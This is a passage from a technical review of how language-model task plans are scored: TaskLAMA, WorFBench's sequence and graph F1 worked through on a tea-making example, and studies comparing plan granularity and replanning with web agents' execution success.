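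A common remedy is to rescale the scores. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) did this in *BERTScore*, where a measure that compares sentences word by word had the same problem. They estimated a floor b by scoring random pairs of sentences, then replaced each score R with (R − b) / (1 − b). If we use the score for repeating the task name as a rough floor for TaskLAMA, the basic model's F1 of 40.1 becomes about 8, and the best F1 of 43.8 becomes about 14. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking, but it makes it clearer how close the model's score is to that of a method that does no planning.

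PaLM's plans had some value. The basic model's Rouge-2 F1 was 10.0, against 1.7 for repeating the task name, so its steps clearly had much more in common with the expert's. Without a second expert's plans to compare, we can't tell whether 44 is poor or close to the best possible.

An F1 of 40 doesn't mean that 40% of the steps were right. A five-step plan has an average similarity of 0.4 if two steps match the expert's perfectly and three are worthless, or if all five vaguely resemble the expert's. The first is a partial plan that someone could complete, but the second may be useless.

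The scores are better suited to comparing methods on the same tasks, if the differences are large enough. The gap between the basic model and the baselines appears on every measure, so it is probably real. The gap between 43.6 and 43.8 is too small to be meaningful after a single run.

Requiring a minimum similarity between matched steps would make the scores easier to interpret. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that use software tools, applies a minimum before Hungarian matching so that dissimilar pairs earn nothing. An evaluator could choose the minimum for plans by having people label pairs of steps as the same or different. Yuan and colleagues did this to set their threshold for removing duplicates, so applying it to the matching as well would take little extra work.

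Checking the final score against human judgment also helps. Pourasghari and colleagues had people rate 79 plans without knowing which system had produced them, and their measure agreed with the ratings at least as well as a language model judge did. Even then, a close match to the expert's steps is only indirect evidence that a plan would work. *How2Everything* (2026) describes scores based on overlap with a reference as easy to compute but poorly calibrated to whether a procedure is valid.

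### Can the model tell which step comes first?

None of the TaskLAMA scores described so far depend on the order of the steps, except Rouge-2, which order affects only through word pairs that span two adjacent steps. Yuan and colleagues tested order separately by giving PaLM pairs of steps from the experts' plans and asking it, yes or no, whether one step should come before the other.

The right answer is "no" both when the steps belong in the opposite order and when either can come first, so "no" is more common than "yes." Asking about every pair of tea steps in both directions gives 20 questions, and the right answer to 11 of them is "no." In TaskLAMA's test, always answering "no dependency" was correct 53.8% of the time.

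| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| PaLM, ten examples | 47.5% |
| PaLM, ten examples with written reasoning | 49.6% |
| Always "no dependency" | 53.8% |
| PaLM, tuned | 78.6% |

The untuned model did worse than a rule that ignores the question. Yuan and colleagues conclude that an understanding of order does not emerge without tuning. But the model may have known a good deal about order without knowing what the annotators counted as a dependency, which the annotators themselves had to be trained to recognize. Tuning may have taught the model that convention and how often the answer is no.

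A second experiment gives this reading some support. Yuan and colleagues took lists from the version of PaLM they had tuned to write steps, and compared several ways of adding arrows between the steps. The simplest was to follow the list's order and draw an arrow from each step to the next. Another was to ask the model about each pair of steps separately. To score the arrows, they matched the model's steps with the expert's, then measured how many words the steps immediately before each matched pair had in common. They did the same for the steps immediately after, and for both sets of neighbours together. The last measure shows whether related steps are close together, but ignores the direction of the arrows.

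| How the arrows were chosen | Steps before | Steps after | All neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the model's list | 18.3 | 17.3 | 20.2 |
| Pairwise questions, ten examples | 13.6 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Pairwise questions, tuned | 18.0 | 17.4 | 19.9 |

The plain list did about as well as the tuned model's answers and clearly better than the untuned model's, so PaLM had put the steps in a fairly sensible order without answering questions about any pair. Tuning on the experts' plans may have helped. Another likely reason is that its original training data contained many recipes and instructions written in order, and far fewer questions about whether two isolated steps could be swapped.

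A list also loses little when a task is nearly sequential. Reading the tea steps A, B, C, D, E as a chain gets three of the four arrows right. It misses the arrow from A to C and adds a false one from A to B, which would mean waiting for the water to boil before reaching for the tea bag.

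## Scoring order and parallel steps

Yuan and colleagues tested the order of one pair of steps at a time, while WorFBench, from Qiao and colleagues, scores the order of a whole plan. The model receives a task, a list of available actions and two worked examples. It writes its steps as a list, then adds arrows between them to make a dependency graph. The list and the graph get separate scores because a model can put steps in a workable order but fail to identify which are independent.

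### How the scoring works

Both scores start with one-to-one matching of the model's steps and the reference steps, ignoring any pair with a similarity below 0.6. TaskLAMA gives partial credit for partial similarity, but here every remaining pair counts fully, so a match at 0.61 is worth as much as an identical step.

Because of this cut-off, a change of wording can change the score. *WorkflowPerturb* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) had language models reword some of the steps in 4,973 reference plans from WorFBench without changing their meaning or the arrows. The graph score should have stayed at 1.0, but it fell below that in about 20% of plans when a tenth of the steps were reworded, and in 59% when half were. The lowest score was 0.27. *WorkflowPerturb* used a cut-off of 0.8, so WorFBench's 0.6 should cause fewer of these errors, but it probably also accepts more false matches.

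For the sequence score, the program generates the orders that the reference graph allows, up to a maximum of 20. It numbers the reference steps by their position in one of these orders and replaces each matched step in the model's list with its number. Then it looks for the longest increasing subsequence, which is the largest set of steps whose numbers rise from left to right. The steps in the set don't have to be next to each other. After repeating this for every order, the program keeps the best length, l. If the model's plan has m steps and the reference has n, the score is:

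```
precision = l / m
recall    = l / n
sequence F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2l / (m + n)
```

The limit of 20 orders rarely matters, since 96% of the test graphs allow 20 or fewer. But five independent steps can be done in 120 orders, so a plan for such a task could follow a valid order and still lose marks.

The graph score uses the largest common induced subgraph. This is the largest set of matched steps on which the two graphs agree completely. For any two steps in the set, either both graphs have the same arrow between them or neither graph has one. If the set contains k steps, the score is:

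```
precision = k / m
recall    = k / n
graph F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2k / (m + n)
```

The graph score therefore counts steps, not arrows. An arrow matters only if it forces a step out of the set.

### Scoring two tea plans

The reference is the tea graph, in which boiling the water (A) and adding the bag (B) both lead to pouring (C), then waiting (D) and removing the bag (E). (WorFBench also adds start and end markers, which this example leaves out.)

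Suppose a model gives the right five steps but puts them in a single line, A→B→C→D→E. This order matches one of the two valid ones, so l is 5 and the sequence score is 2 × 5 / (5 + 5) = 1.0.

As a graph, the line has the false arrow A→B and lacks A→C. Both differences involve A, so removing it leaves B, C, D and E with the same three arrows in both graphs. That makes k 4 and the graph score 2 × 4 / 10 = 0.8. The model loses a fifth of the marks because its line makes B depend on A, when the two steps are independent.

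Now suppose the model also swaps C and D, so the plan is A→B→D→C→E and the waiting comes before the pouring. Numbered by the order A, B, C, D, E, the list becomes 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. The longest increasing subsequence leaves out either the 4 or the 3, so its length l is 4. The other valid order gives an l of only 3. The sequence score is 2 × 4 / 10 = 0.8.

The graph score falls much further. Five steps make ten pairs, and the two graphs now match on only three of them: A and D, A and E, and B and E. No three steps match on every pair, so k is 2 and the score is 2 × 2 / 10 = 0.4. Even this score reflects a trivial match, because the two graphs have in common only the absence of an arrow directly joining the two steps.

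### What models scored in 2024

Qiao and colleagues averaged the scores over four kinds of task: calling software tools, solving problems, acting in simulated environments and following wikiHow-style instructions. These are some of the averages, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Sequence | Graph | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.70 | 52.53 | 14.17 |
| GPT-4 | 67.32 | 52.47 | 14.85 |
| o1-preview | 66.70 | 51.63 | 15.07 |
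| Qwen-2-72B | 67.24 | 50.46 | 16.78 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.60 | 49.59 | 15.01 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 60.39 | 43.69 | 16.70 |
| GLM-4-9B | 53.85 | 33.80 | 20.05 |

Every model scored 14 to 20 points lower on graphs than on sequences. The wikiHow tasks were the hardest, and GPT-4 scored only 56.30 and 36.36 on them. o1-preview, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time, led on problem-solving but had no advantage overall.

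GPT-4's sequence score also tended to fall as the number of steps in a plan grew, and its graph score tended to fall as the number of arrows grew. The plans were short compared with real projects, averaging 4.17 steps, and few had more than ten. The longer plans may also have come from harder kinds of task, so length may not fully explain the lower scores.

Training on similar examples helped a great deal. Qiao and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen-2-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, on WorFBench's training set of about 18,700 plans. They then tested them on familiar kinds of task and on two collections that were not in the training data: Seal-Tools, where the model calls software functions, and InterCodeSQL, where it queries a database. These are the graph scores:

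| Model | Familiar tasks | Seal-Tools | InterCodeSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52.47 | 80.25 | 54.36 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 43.69 | 74.75 | 39.72 |
| Qwen-2-7B, tuned | 70.38 | 82.82 | 48.72 |
| InternLM-2.5-7B | 45.03 | 74.43 | 42.20 |
| InternLM-2.5-7B, tuned | 69.33 | 83.72 | 50.97 |

Tuning added 24 to 27 points on familiar tasks but only 8 or 9 on new ones. The tuned models outscored GPT-4 on Seal-Tools, where plans average two or three steps, but not on InterCodeSQL. They had probably learned both planning skill and the conventions of WorFBench's reference plans, such as how finely to divide a household task. Those conventions would help much less on a new dataset.

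### Four types of error

To see what went wrong, Qiao and colleagues read the plans for which GPT-4's graph score was below 0.5 and sorted most of the errors into four types:

- Granularity: the steps are not as small as the available actions require. "Boil the water and put a bag in the cup" would be an error if those were two separate actions.
- Explicitness: a step is too vague to act on, such as "get things ready".
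- Graph: the steps are right, but the arrows are wrong.
- Format: the program can't read the answer because it doesn't follow the required layout.

Only the graph errors are purely about dependencies. A vague step also lowers the graph score, because it may not match anything in the reference, and a format error may have nothing to do with planning. A low graph score therefore does not by itself show that a model misunderstood which steps depend on which.

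Two answers from o1-preview show the difference. One request combined three unrelated jobs: checking an access log for malicious activity, looking up a library's network policy, and collecting publicity figures for a marketing campaign. The model listed all three correctly but made the other two depend on the log check. Any order is valid here, so the list deserves full marks for sequence. The graphs match only on the last two jobs, so the graph score is 0.67, excluding the start and end markers.

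The other task was to put a cool potato in a garbage can. The reference plan was to find the potato, take it, go to the fridge, cool it, go to the garbage can and put it in. o1-preview went straight to the fridge and took out a "cool potato", assuming that it was already there. Qiao and colleagues classify this as a granularity error, but the problem seems to be the false assumption, since dividing the same plan more finely would not have helped. They do attribute most of the errors, including this one, to missing knowledge of the environment.

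### How much of the gap comes from the scoring?

Qiao and colleagues conclude that planning a graph is harder for models than planning a sequence. But the two scores are calculated differently, which could explain part of any gap between them.

A single wrong arrow doesn't lower the graph score much, because it creates a disagreement about only one pair of steps. Removing either step resolves the disagreement, so k falls by one. But one planning mistake often changes several arrows. Swapping C and D in the tea plan changed three of its four arrows and halved the graph score, while the sequence score fell by only a fifth.

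Other measures give quite different results. *Raven* (2026), a paper on a system that divides work among several agents, scores dependency graphs in two further ways. Edge F1 compares the arrows themselves, after removing any that a longer path already implies. Partial order accuracy takes every pair of steps that the two plans share and checks whether the first comes before the second, after it, or in no fixed order. Applied to five versions of the tea plan, the four measures give:

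| Tea plan | Sequence F1 | Graph F1 | Edge F1 | Partial order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B→C→D→E | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Same line with C and D swapped | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Same line in reverse, from E to A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reference graph without the arrow A→C | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Reference graph with a harmless extra step between C and D | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

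The graph score is the same for a plan with two neighbouring steps swapped as for one that is completely backwards. It also doesn't distinguish a needless arrow from a missing one. The straight line and the plan without the arrow from A to C both score 0.8, although the first still makes good tea and only wastes some time, while the second could let an agent pour the water before it boils.

Unnecessary arrows do slow a plan down, because they make independent steps wait for each other. Qiao and colleagues estimated that running independent steps in parallel would cut the average time for a set of tool-use tasks by between a fifth and a third. Still, a slow plan is better for most users than one that fails.

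The last row of the table shows how the scoring can create a gap even when a model puts the steps in the right order. If the model adds "stir the tea" after pouring, its graph has C→stir→D where the reference has C→D. The program ignores the extra step when comparing arrows because it has no match, then counts a disagreement because no arrow directly connects C and D. The model therefore loses marks twice, once for the extra step and once for the missing arrow. The gap of 18 points is larger than GPT-4's average gap of about 15. Leaving out a step in the middle of a plan has a similar effect.

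In one WorFBench experiment, Qiao and colleagues removed this problem by giving some of the models the reference steps in a valid order and asking them only for the arrows. GPT-4's graph score rose from 52.47 to 74.63, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 52.53 to 75.72. Nearly half of the marks GPT-4 had lost on graphs were therefore due to its steps rather than its understanding of dependencies.

The other half is harder to dismiss, because an average of 75 with perfect steps still means a lot of disagreement about arrows. In a four-step plan, one wrong arrow gives a score of 75, so GPT-4's result is roughly what one mistake per plan would produce. Some of those disagreements may come from differences in convention or from errors in the reference arrows, which GPT-4 also drew. It would help to know what a model would score by joining the given steps in a line. If that score were close to 75,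 GPT-4's arrows would have added little to the list it was given.

Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap on familiar tasks, from 16.7 points to 9.0 for Qwen-2-7B and from 17.0 to 9.7 for InternLM-2.5-7B. Small models can evidently learn to draw arrows that match the reference much more closely. The 2024 models probably had real difficulty with parallel steps, but the 15-point gap is not a good estimate of how much.

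### Has the gap narrowed?

The most direct test would be to run a current model on WorFBench and compare its sequence and graph scores. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) reran the benchmark on small open models to measure how much ability they lose when compressed to save memory. Qwen2.5-7B had an average F1 of 44%, while a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had only 20%, so training a small model to reason at length can make its plans worse. A single average doesn't show whether the gap between sequence and graph scores changed, and we can't infer much about the best models from ones this small.

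*Raven* evaluates newer models on a test designed for dependencies. Each of its 140 requests resembles a workplace task and needs two to four specialist agents, for research, coding, writing content, and running long jobs. The model has to decide which specialists to use and which of them need another's output. Claude Opus 5 wrote the reference graphs, and another model wrote requests to fit them, which human experts reviewed. Node F1 measures whether the plan includes the right specialists.

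On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the Raven system reached a Node F1 of 0.963 and an Edge F1 of 0.897. The best results from the two rival systems on the same model were 0.854 and 0.813. All three systems had a lower Edge F1 than Node F1 on both this model and Qwen3.8-27B, so by this measure, identifying dependencies was still harder than choosing specialists.

With Qwen3.8-27B, Raven scored 0.950 on partial order accuracy and 0.923 on Node F1. When the plan included the right specialists, it usually had them in the right order too. Partial order accuracy differs from Edge F1 partly because choosing a wrong specialist also creates wrong arrows, which lower Edge F1 but not partial order accuracy.

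These scores look far better than those of 2024, but the graphs average only 2.72 nodes, and in 98 of the 140 tasks the specialists work one after another. GPT-4 did well on similarly short plans in 2024, scoring 96.58 for sequence and 80.25 for graphs on Seal-Tools. Raven's developers also built the benchmark where it came first. The results show that current models can handle small dependency graphs well, but they don't show how the models would do on a plan with 15 steps and several parallel branches.

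*ComfyUI-R1* (2025) uses WorFBench's two scores for image-generation workflows and adds a check that the output is a valid graph. *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (2026) scores the steps and the links separately, without using the common subgraph. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a finished dependency graph and tests only how well it distributes the work, not whether it could have built the graph itself.

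Several teams now run the workflows instead of comparing graphs. *FlowMind* (2026) counts a workflow as correct if its outputs match the known answers, whatever its structure. *Chat2Workflow* (2026) tests whether workflows from models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have a valid format, and whether they solve the task. It finds that workflows with a valid format often fail when run. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of such systems, recommends reporting graph quality and task outcome separately, because a plausible graph can execute poorly.

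## Comparing levels of detail and their effect on execution

One-to-one matching lowers a plan's score when the plan is longer or shorter than the expert's, even if it is correct. If the expert's plan has n steps and the model's has m, the number of pairs can't exceed the smaller of the two, so the highest possible F1 is:

```
highest F1 = 2 × min(m, n) / (m + n)
```

Suppose a model splits each of the expert's five tea steps in two, for example by listing "fill the kettle" and "bring it to the boil" separately. The ten steps make good tea, but their F1 can't exceed 2 × 5 / 15 = 0.67. A coarse plan with only two steps, "boil water" and "brew the tea", can't exceed 2 × 2 / 7 = 0.57. Both limits are below the 0.89 scored by the four-step plan that leaves out boiling the water.

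A low score is sometimes fair, as with WorFBench's granularity errors, where the steps were too large for the available actions. To learn whether a difference in detail matters, an evaluator must identify the difference and then test how well an agent carries out each version. Aghzal and colleagues did both for 104 web tasks.

### Six categories and two denominators

They gave GPT-5-nano the model's plan and the expert's plan, whose steps came from annotators' key nodes, and had it classify every step. Most of these examples are theirs:

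| Category | Expert's step | Model's step |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | Go to the e-gift card purchase page | `(open_gift_card_section)` |
| Partial | Search for Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015 | `(filter_by_year "before 2015")` |
| Decomposed | Add the highest rated activity to your wish list | `(select_top_result)` and `(add_to_wishlist)` |
| Missing | Boil water (a tea example) | None |
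| Unmatched | None | `(verify_walkthrough_loaded)`, in a plan for finding a guide to a Zelda game |

The sixth category, matched, covers every model step that corresponds to an expert step, whether wholly, partly or as one piece of a split. A model that splits a step therefore loses a perfect match, but its matched rate doesn't fall. A partial match can be much more serious than a split. The Audi filter includes cars from before 1992 and leaves out those from 2015, so an agent that followed it exactly would get the wrong results.

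The perfect, partial, decomposed and missing rates are shares of the expert's steps, while the matched and unmatched rates are shares of the model's steps. Each group adds up to 100%. The two kinds of share are easy to mix up. When GPT-5-nano planned in plain language, the decomposed rate was 29.5% and the unmatched rate was 29.4%, but the first is about 93 steps across the 104 tasks and the second is about 168, because the model wrote far more steps than the expert. The paper defines the rate of perfect matches as a share of the expert's steps, but in one place describes it as a share of the model's.

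### How the plans differed

Each model planned every task twice, once in plain language and once in PDDL. The expert's plans averaged 3.04 subgoals. The other figures, apart from plan length, are percentages:

| Model and format | Perfect | Partial | Decomposed | Missing | Unmatched | Subgoals per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, plain language | 60.6 | 5.7 | 29.5 | 4.2 | 29.4 | 5.51 |
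| GPT-5-nano, PDDL | 67.7 | 7.4 | 22.7 | 2.2 | 15.4 | 4.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain language | 54.9 | 6.8 | 30.8 | 7.5 | 17.4 | 4.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, PDDL | 66.7 | 4.8 | 21.2 | 7.3 | 10.1 | 3.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain language | 61.4 | 8.5 | 18.5 | 11.6 | 21.6 | 3.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, PDDL | 64.3 | 7.2 | 16.1 | 12.4 | 18.3 | 3.19 |

GPT-5-nano rarely left out anything the expert included. It mostly differed from the expert by splitting steps or adding new ones. The rates and plan lengths imply that when it split a step, it usually produced about two, which fits the limit Yuan and colleagues chose for their relaxed matching.

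One-to-one matching would have hidden this, because at the average lengths a plain-language plan couldn't score above 0.71 and a PDDL plan couldn't score above 0.82, even if every step was right.

PDDL raised GPT-5-nano's rate of perfect matches by seven percentage points, but it did not make the plans more complete. Plans missed or only partly covered 9.9% of expert steps in plain language and 9.6% in PDDL. The rate rose because the model split fewer steps when it used PDDL. It also added fewer surplus steps. The average plan had about 1.6 steps with no counterpart in the expert's plan in plain language and 0.7 in PDDL, which accounts for most of the difference in length.

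The extra perfect matches are only about 22 of the expert's 316 steps, so chance could explain some of the gain. The fall in unmatched steps is larger. Both changes appear in all three models, which makes them more convincing.

Gemini's plans were the closest to the expert's in length, partly because they left things out. In both formats, they missed or only partly covered about a fifth of the expert's steps. Ranking the plans by number of steps alone would have put Gemini first despite these gaps.

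### Why PDDL made the plans shorter

The language model, not a planning program, wrote each PDDL plan as a list of calls such as `(search "red t-shirt")`, `(filter_by_price "low")` and `(select_top_result)`. It then defined those actions, choosing preconditions and effects that made the existing plan consistent, as the prompt required. The definitions therefore couldn't reveal a mistake in the plan.

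The plans are shorter probably more because of the notation than because of formal reasoning. A function name leaves little room for commentary or fallback options, which plain language encourages. One plain-language plan for finding a men's winter coat on clearance had eight steps, including reviewing the results, checking the coat's details, and loosening the filters and trying again if nothing qualified.

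Some of these extra steps are sensible. A real shop may have no coats on clearance, and a plan that allows for this could keep the agent from getting stuck. The expert's plans had no such branches, so a useful fallback counted as unmatched, just as a pointless step did.

The best format also seems to depend on which models write and carry out the plan. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović et al., 2026) compared numbered lists, checklists, pseudocode and narrative paragraphs on 158 difficult tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. A task counted as completed if the agent succeeded at least once in five runs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out plans written by GPT-4.1-mini, it completed 10.7% of the tasks with numbered lists and 7.0% with pseudocode. When Gemini also wrote the plans, the order reversed, with 5.7% for lists and 8.2% for pseudocode. These differences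 are only four to six tasks, so they are weak evidence for any particular format, but they suggest that PDDL's advantage with one small model might not carry over to another.

### Carrying out the plans

When Aghzal and colleagues had the agents follow the expert's plans, each agent worked on one subgoal at a time. After the agent acted, GPT-5-nano examined the page and the action history to judge whether the subgoal was complete.

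The agent running on GPT-5-nano completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of the expert's plans, close to its 36.4% success rate on the tasks themselves. The other two agents succeeded even less often, so all three would have failed most tasks even with a planner that reproduced the expert's plans exactly.

Many of the failures had little to do with the plan. In one case the subgoal was to filter for the "Safety department", but the agent clicked a button labelled "Safety" and landed on a page about the company's safety practices. These are some of GPT-5-nano's recurring problems:

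| Problem | How often |
|---|---|
| The action changed nothing on the page | 34.2% of all actions |
| The agent was outside the website it was supposed to use | 16.7% of all actions |
| The agent went directly to an address that didn't exist | 32.0% of attempts to open an address |
| The agent repeated the same action more than three times | 10.4% of failures |

The other models failed in somewhat different ways. About 41% of Gemini's actions changed nothing, compared with about a quarter of Claude's. Claude invented fewer addresses but was more likely to repeat an action that had failed.

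How the model specified its actions also affected the kind of errors it made. When GPT-5-nano had to write out each action and its target, 34% of the actions were invalid because they referred to something that wasn't on the page. When it chose from a numbered list, only 2% were invalid. But with the list, it tended to choose arbitrarily when unsure, so fewer invalid actions didn't necessarily mean better decisions.

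The plan still made a difference. GPT-5-nano did best with the expert's plans, only slightly worse with its own PDDL plans, and worst with its own plain-language plans. It used an average of 7.08 actions with the expert's plans, 8.89 with PDDL and 11.94 with plain language. If the plain-language plans had only divided the same work into smaller pieces, the number of actions should have stayed about the same as with the expert's plans. Instead it was almost 70% higher, which suggests that the extra steps gave the agent more to do, or that it wasted more actions on steps it couldn't complete.

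Splitting a step could also help. When subgoals were written in plain language, 68% of the splits turned a subgoal that the agent had been unable to carry out into steps that it could, compared with 73% in PDDL. For example, "Add the highest rated activity to your wish list" may be too much for a weak agent, which might manage if it were told to find the activity and then save it. But Aghzal and colleagues found that splitting an already compact subgoal could make it harder to carry out. More detail probably helps when a step is too large for the agent, and hurts when it adds work or relies on assumptions about a page the planner hasn't seen.

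The plan sometimes matters little. In one task, the agent had to find deals at the Great Escape, a Six Flags park. GPT-5-nano's three-step PDDL plan seems reasonable: open the deals section, select the park and extract the deals. The agent found a menu of parks but failed three times to select the right one and never reached the deals. A more detailed plan might have helped it operate the menu, but the planner saw only the homepage and couldn't have known that the menu would be a problem.

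### Replanning made the plans less like the expert's

When a subgoal failed, the agent could replan once. The model received the old plan, the actions so far and the reason for the failure. It then decided whether to start again or continue from the last successful step. These are the results for GPT-5-nano, in percentages:

| Category | Plain language, before | Plain language, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
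|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60.6 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 59.0 |
| Partial | 5.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Decomposed | 29.5 | 33.8 | 22.7 | 19.6 |
| Missing | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| Unmatched | 29.4 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

In both formats, the new plans had fewer perfect matches with the expert's. Yet GPT-5-nano completed more subgoals and achieved more of the users' goals. Claude also improved, but Gemini gained very little, perhaps because it was poor at carrying out any plan.

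The paper's results table says 70.6% of plain-language steps matched the expert's before replanning, but one passage of the text says 79.6%. The table's figure is almost certainly right, because it and the unmatched rate of 29.4% add up to 100%. By that figure, the matched rate fell by 5.6 points after replanning, to 65.0%, rather than by 14.6 points.

Aghzal and colleagues suggest that the new plans worked better because the model had explored the website. This is plausible, since a planner that has already tried the park menu and failed can look for another way to reach the deals, even if the expert never needed one.

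The web study's result calls for caution because replanning also gave the agent a second attempt, and repeated attempts can raise success without any new information. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* reports that in ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4 that divided its tasks into subgoals succeeded in 84% of them, and in 96% when it could retry three times. Letting the web agent try its original plan again would have been a better control.

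The other problem is that some steps counted as missing may already have been completed. If the model chose to continue an old plan, its instructions were to write only the remaining steps, so a judge comparing those with the expert's full plan would count the completed ones as missing. This could explain why the missing rate for PDDL rose from 2.2% to 14.5%, although the rate for plain language didn't rise. If the judge did compare the plans this way, some of PDDL's apparent drift from the expert comes from leaving out completed steps.

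### What likeness to an expert measures

Before replanning, GPT-5-nano's PDDL plans were closer to the expert's than its plain-language plans were, and they worked better. After replanning, the plans were less like the expert's but more successful. Similarity to the expert's plan is therefore useful evidence of whether a model has understood the request, but weaker evidence of whether its plan suits a particular agent and website.

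The expert's level of detail also depends partly on the annotation method. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to match the abstraction level of human reasoning, but their reference plans contain only the key nodes. A person writing instructions for a colleague might easily have used more than three steps.

The Six Flags task has a similar problem. Its reference plan was to open the park's page and then its ticket store, and neither step mentioned deals. Both of GPT-5-nano's plans mentioned deals, so they differed from the reference even though they stayed close to the user's words.

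Other measures that judge a plan without executing it have the same weakness. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* had a language model rate plans for ALFWorld from 0 to 3, then compared the ratings with task success. The correlation was never above 0.181 across two models and several ways of planning. Most of the average ratings were above 2.4, and a measure that scores nearly every plan highly can't separate good plans from bad ones very well. The low correlation may reflect a lenient judge as well as the influence of execution.

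Subgoals that look odd to a person can also work. *SCOPE* (2025) trained agents to craft items in a text-based environment, using subgoals derived from example runs. The language model's subgoals were much harder to interpret than hand-designed ones, such as holding a newly crafted intermediate item, but the hand-designed subgoals improved success by only 2%. These agents had practised with their subgoals, so they could adapt to strange ones. An agent seeing a plan for the first time would probably depend more on its clarity.

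The web results have further limits. Execution failures in such small models are weak evidence of how the strongest agents would perform. GPT-5-nano also wrote plans, carried them out and judged all the results, including its own. Aghzal and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand and agreed with 41 out of 50 on whether a subgoal was complete and 43 out of 50 on whether the agent had achieved the task. They report no similar check of the alignment categories, on which every comparison with the expert's plans depends. Claude's results also contain a small error, as the matched and unmatched rates for plain language add up to 101%.

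### A small audit in a grid world

A much smaller test found a similar excess of detail. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) had Qwen-2.5:14b, an open model from 2024, plan 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple worlds where an agent moves between squares, picks up keys and opens doors. The model's plans averaged 8.0 subgoals, compared with about 3.6 in the reference plans prepared by people. Its plans covered 54.8% of the reference subgoals in the right order, and about 5.3 subgoals per plan matched nothing in the reference plans.

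The model often described single movements, such as "Turn left to face the wall", where the reference had "go to the key". The prompt may have encouraged this, because it allowed up to 12 subgoals without specifying their size. For subgoal lists of average length, one-to-one matching would have limited the F1 to 0.62.

The audit's crude matching rule counted a model subgoal as a match if it contained at least half of the important words in a reference subgoal. "Face the door" therefore matches "unlock the door", because "door" is one of the two important words in the reference. A series of turns and forward moves might match nothing, even if it takes the agent to the key. The coverage of 54.8% could be too high or too low, and it isn't comparable with the web study's rates, because that study used a language model to judge the meaning of each step.

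The wording caused a practical failure when Hounwanou and colleagues used the plans to guide an agent. The program that tracked progress looked for phrases like "pick up" and "unlock the door". It never recognised any of the model's subgoals as complete, although a person following the plan could have, so the agent kept the first subgoal for the whole of every run. The agent succeeded in 9.3% of its later training runs, compared with 28.1% for an agent without a plan. These figures don't show that planning was harmful, because both agents had received far less training than the task normally requires and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The tracking failure does show that the planner, the agent and any progress checker need to use the same kind of subgoal.

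### How much detail an agent needs

Longer plans are harder to follow completely. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* measured how often agents carried out every step of their own plans in the right order, allowing extra actions in between. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 did so for 39% of plans with four or five steps, 31% with six or seven, and 10% with eight to ten. A roughly one in five chance of dropping each step would produce a similar decline. Longer plans may therefore fail more often because they have more steps to miss, even if they are no more confusing.

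Very specific steps can also make an agent inflexible. Zambrano and colleagues saw agents fail because their plans specified exact words or sections to look for, when a looser search would have worked. But the effect was small on their 14 easiest tasks, where nearly every combination of model and format solved every task at least once.

*Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of detail more directly, using instructions for the same household task written at several levels. Agents trained in a simulator showed a U-shaped pattern, with high success on detailed instructions, the lowest success at a medium level of detail, and higher success again on broad instructions.

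Success may have recovered with broad instructions because the agents learned to ignore them rather than break them down. A broad instruction is easier to guess from what the agent can see. Removing the instructions altogether reduced success by 36.3 points for agents trained on detailed instructions but by only 20.0 points for those trained on broad ones. These agents had learned specific tasks in a simulator, so the U-shape may not apply to a general language model following a written plan.

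Huang and colleagues also looked for a better measure of detail than instruction length. They used "width", the largest number of facts that an agent must keep track of at once. When cleaning the second of two shoes, for example, the agent must hold the rag, keep it wet, leave the first shoe clean and track the distance to the second, which gives a width of four. Success fell as width increased, for both short and long tasks, but had no consistent relationship with the number of words, objects or verbs. A plan with more steps is therefore not always easier to carry out, because difficulty may depend on how much the agent has to coordinate within each step. However, calculating width requires a formal description of the task and an optimal plan, which an evaluator won't have for most websites.

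The right level of detail also depends on how much the planner knows. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey of agents on long tasks, concludes that dividing a task more finely is not always better, and that the best level of detail depends on how uncertain the task is. Detailed steps are useful when the planner knows what the agent will encounter. On an unfamiliar website, a broad subgoal such as "find the park's current deals" may be safer than a list of guesses about menus and buttons.

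An agent can also postpone deciding how detailed its plan should be. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) describes a system that starts with a broad plan and adds detail according to the task's complexity, and reports higher success and greater efficiency. Such a system is harder to compare with an expert's reference plan, because its first plan may be coarser than the reference and its last one finer. The two could get very different scores even if the agent never changed its approach.

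## Checking subgoals by running them in a simulator

A simulator can give credit to any plan that reaches the goal, but it runs actions, such as "open the fridge", whereas a subgoal is a state, such as "the fridge is clean". Before an agent can carry out a subgoal, something has to work out which actions would bring about that state.

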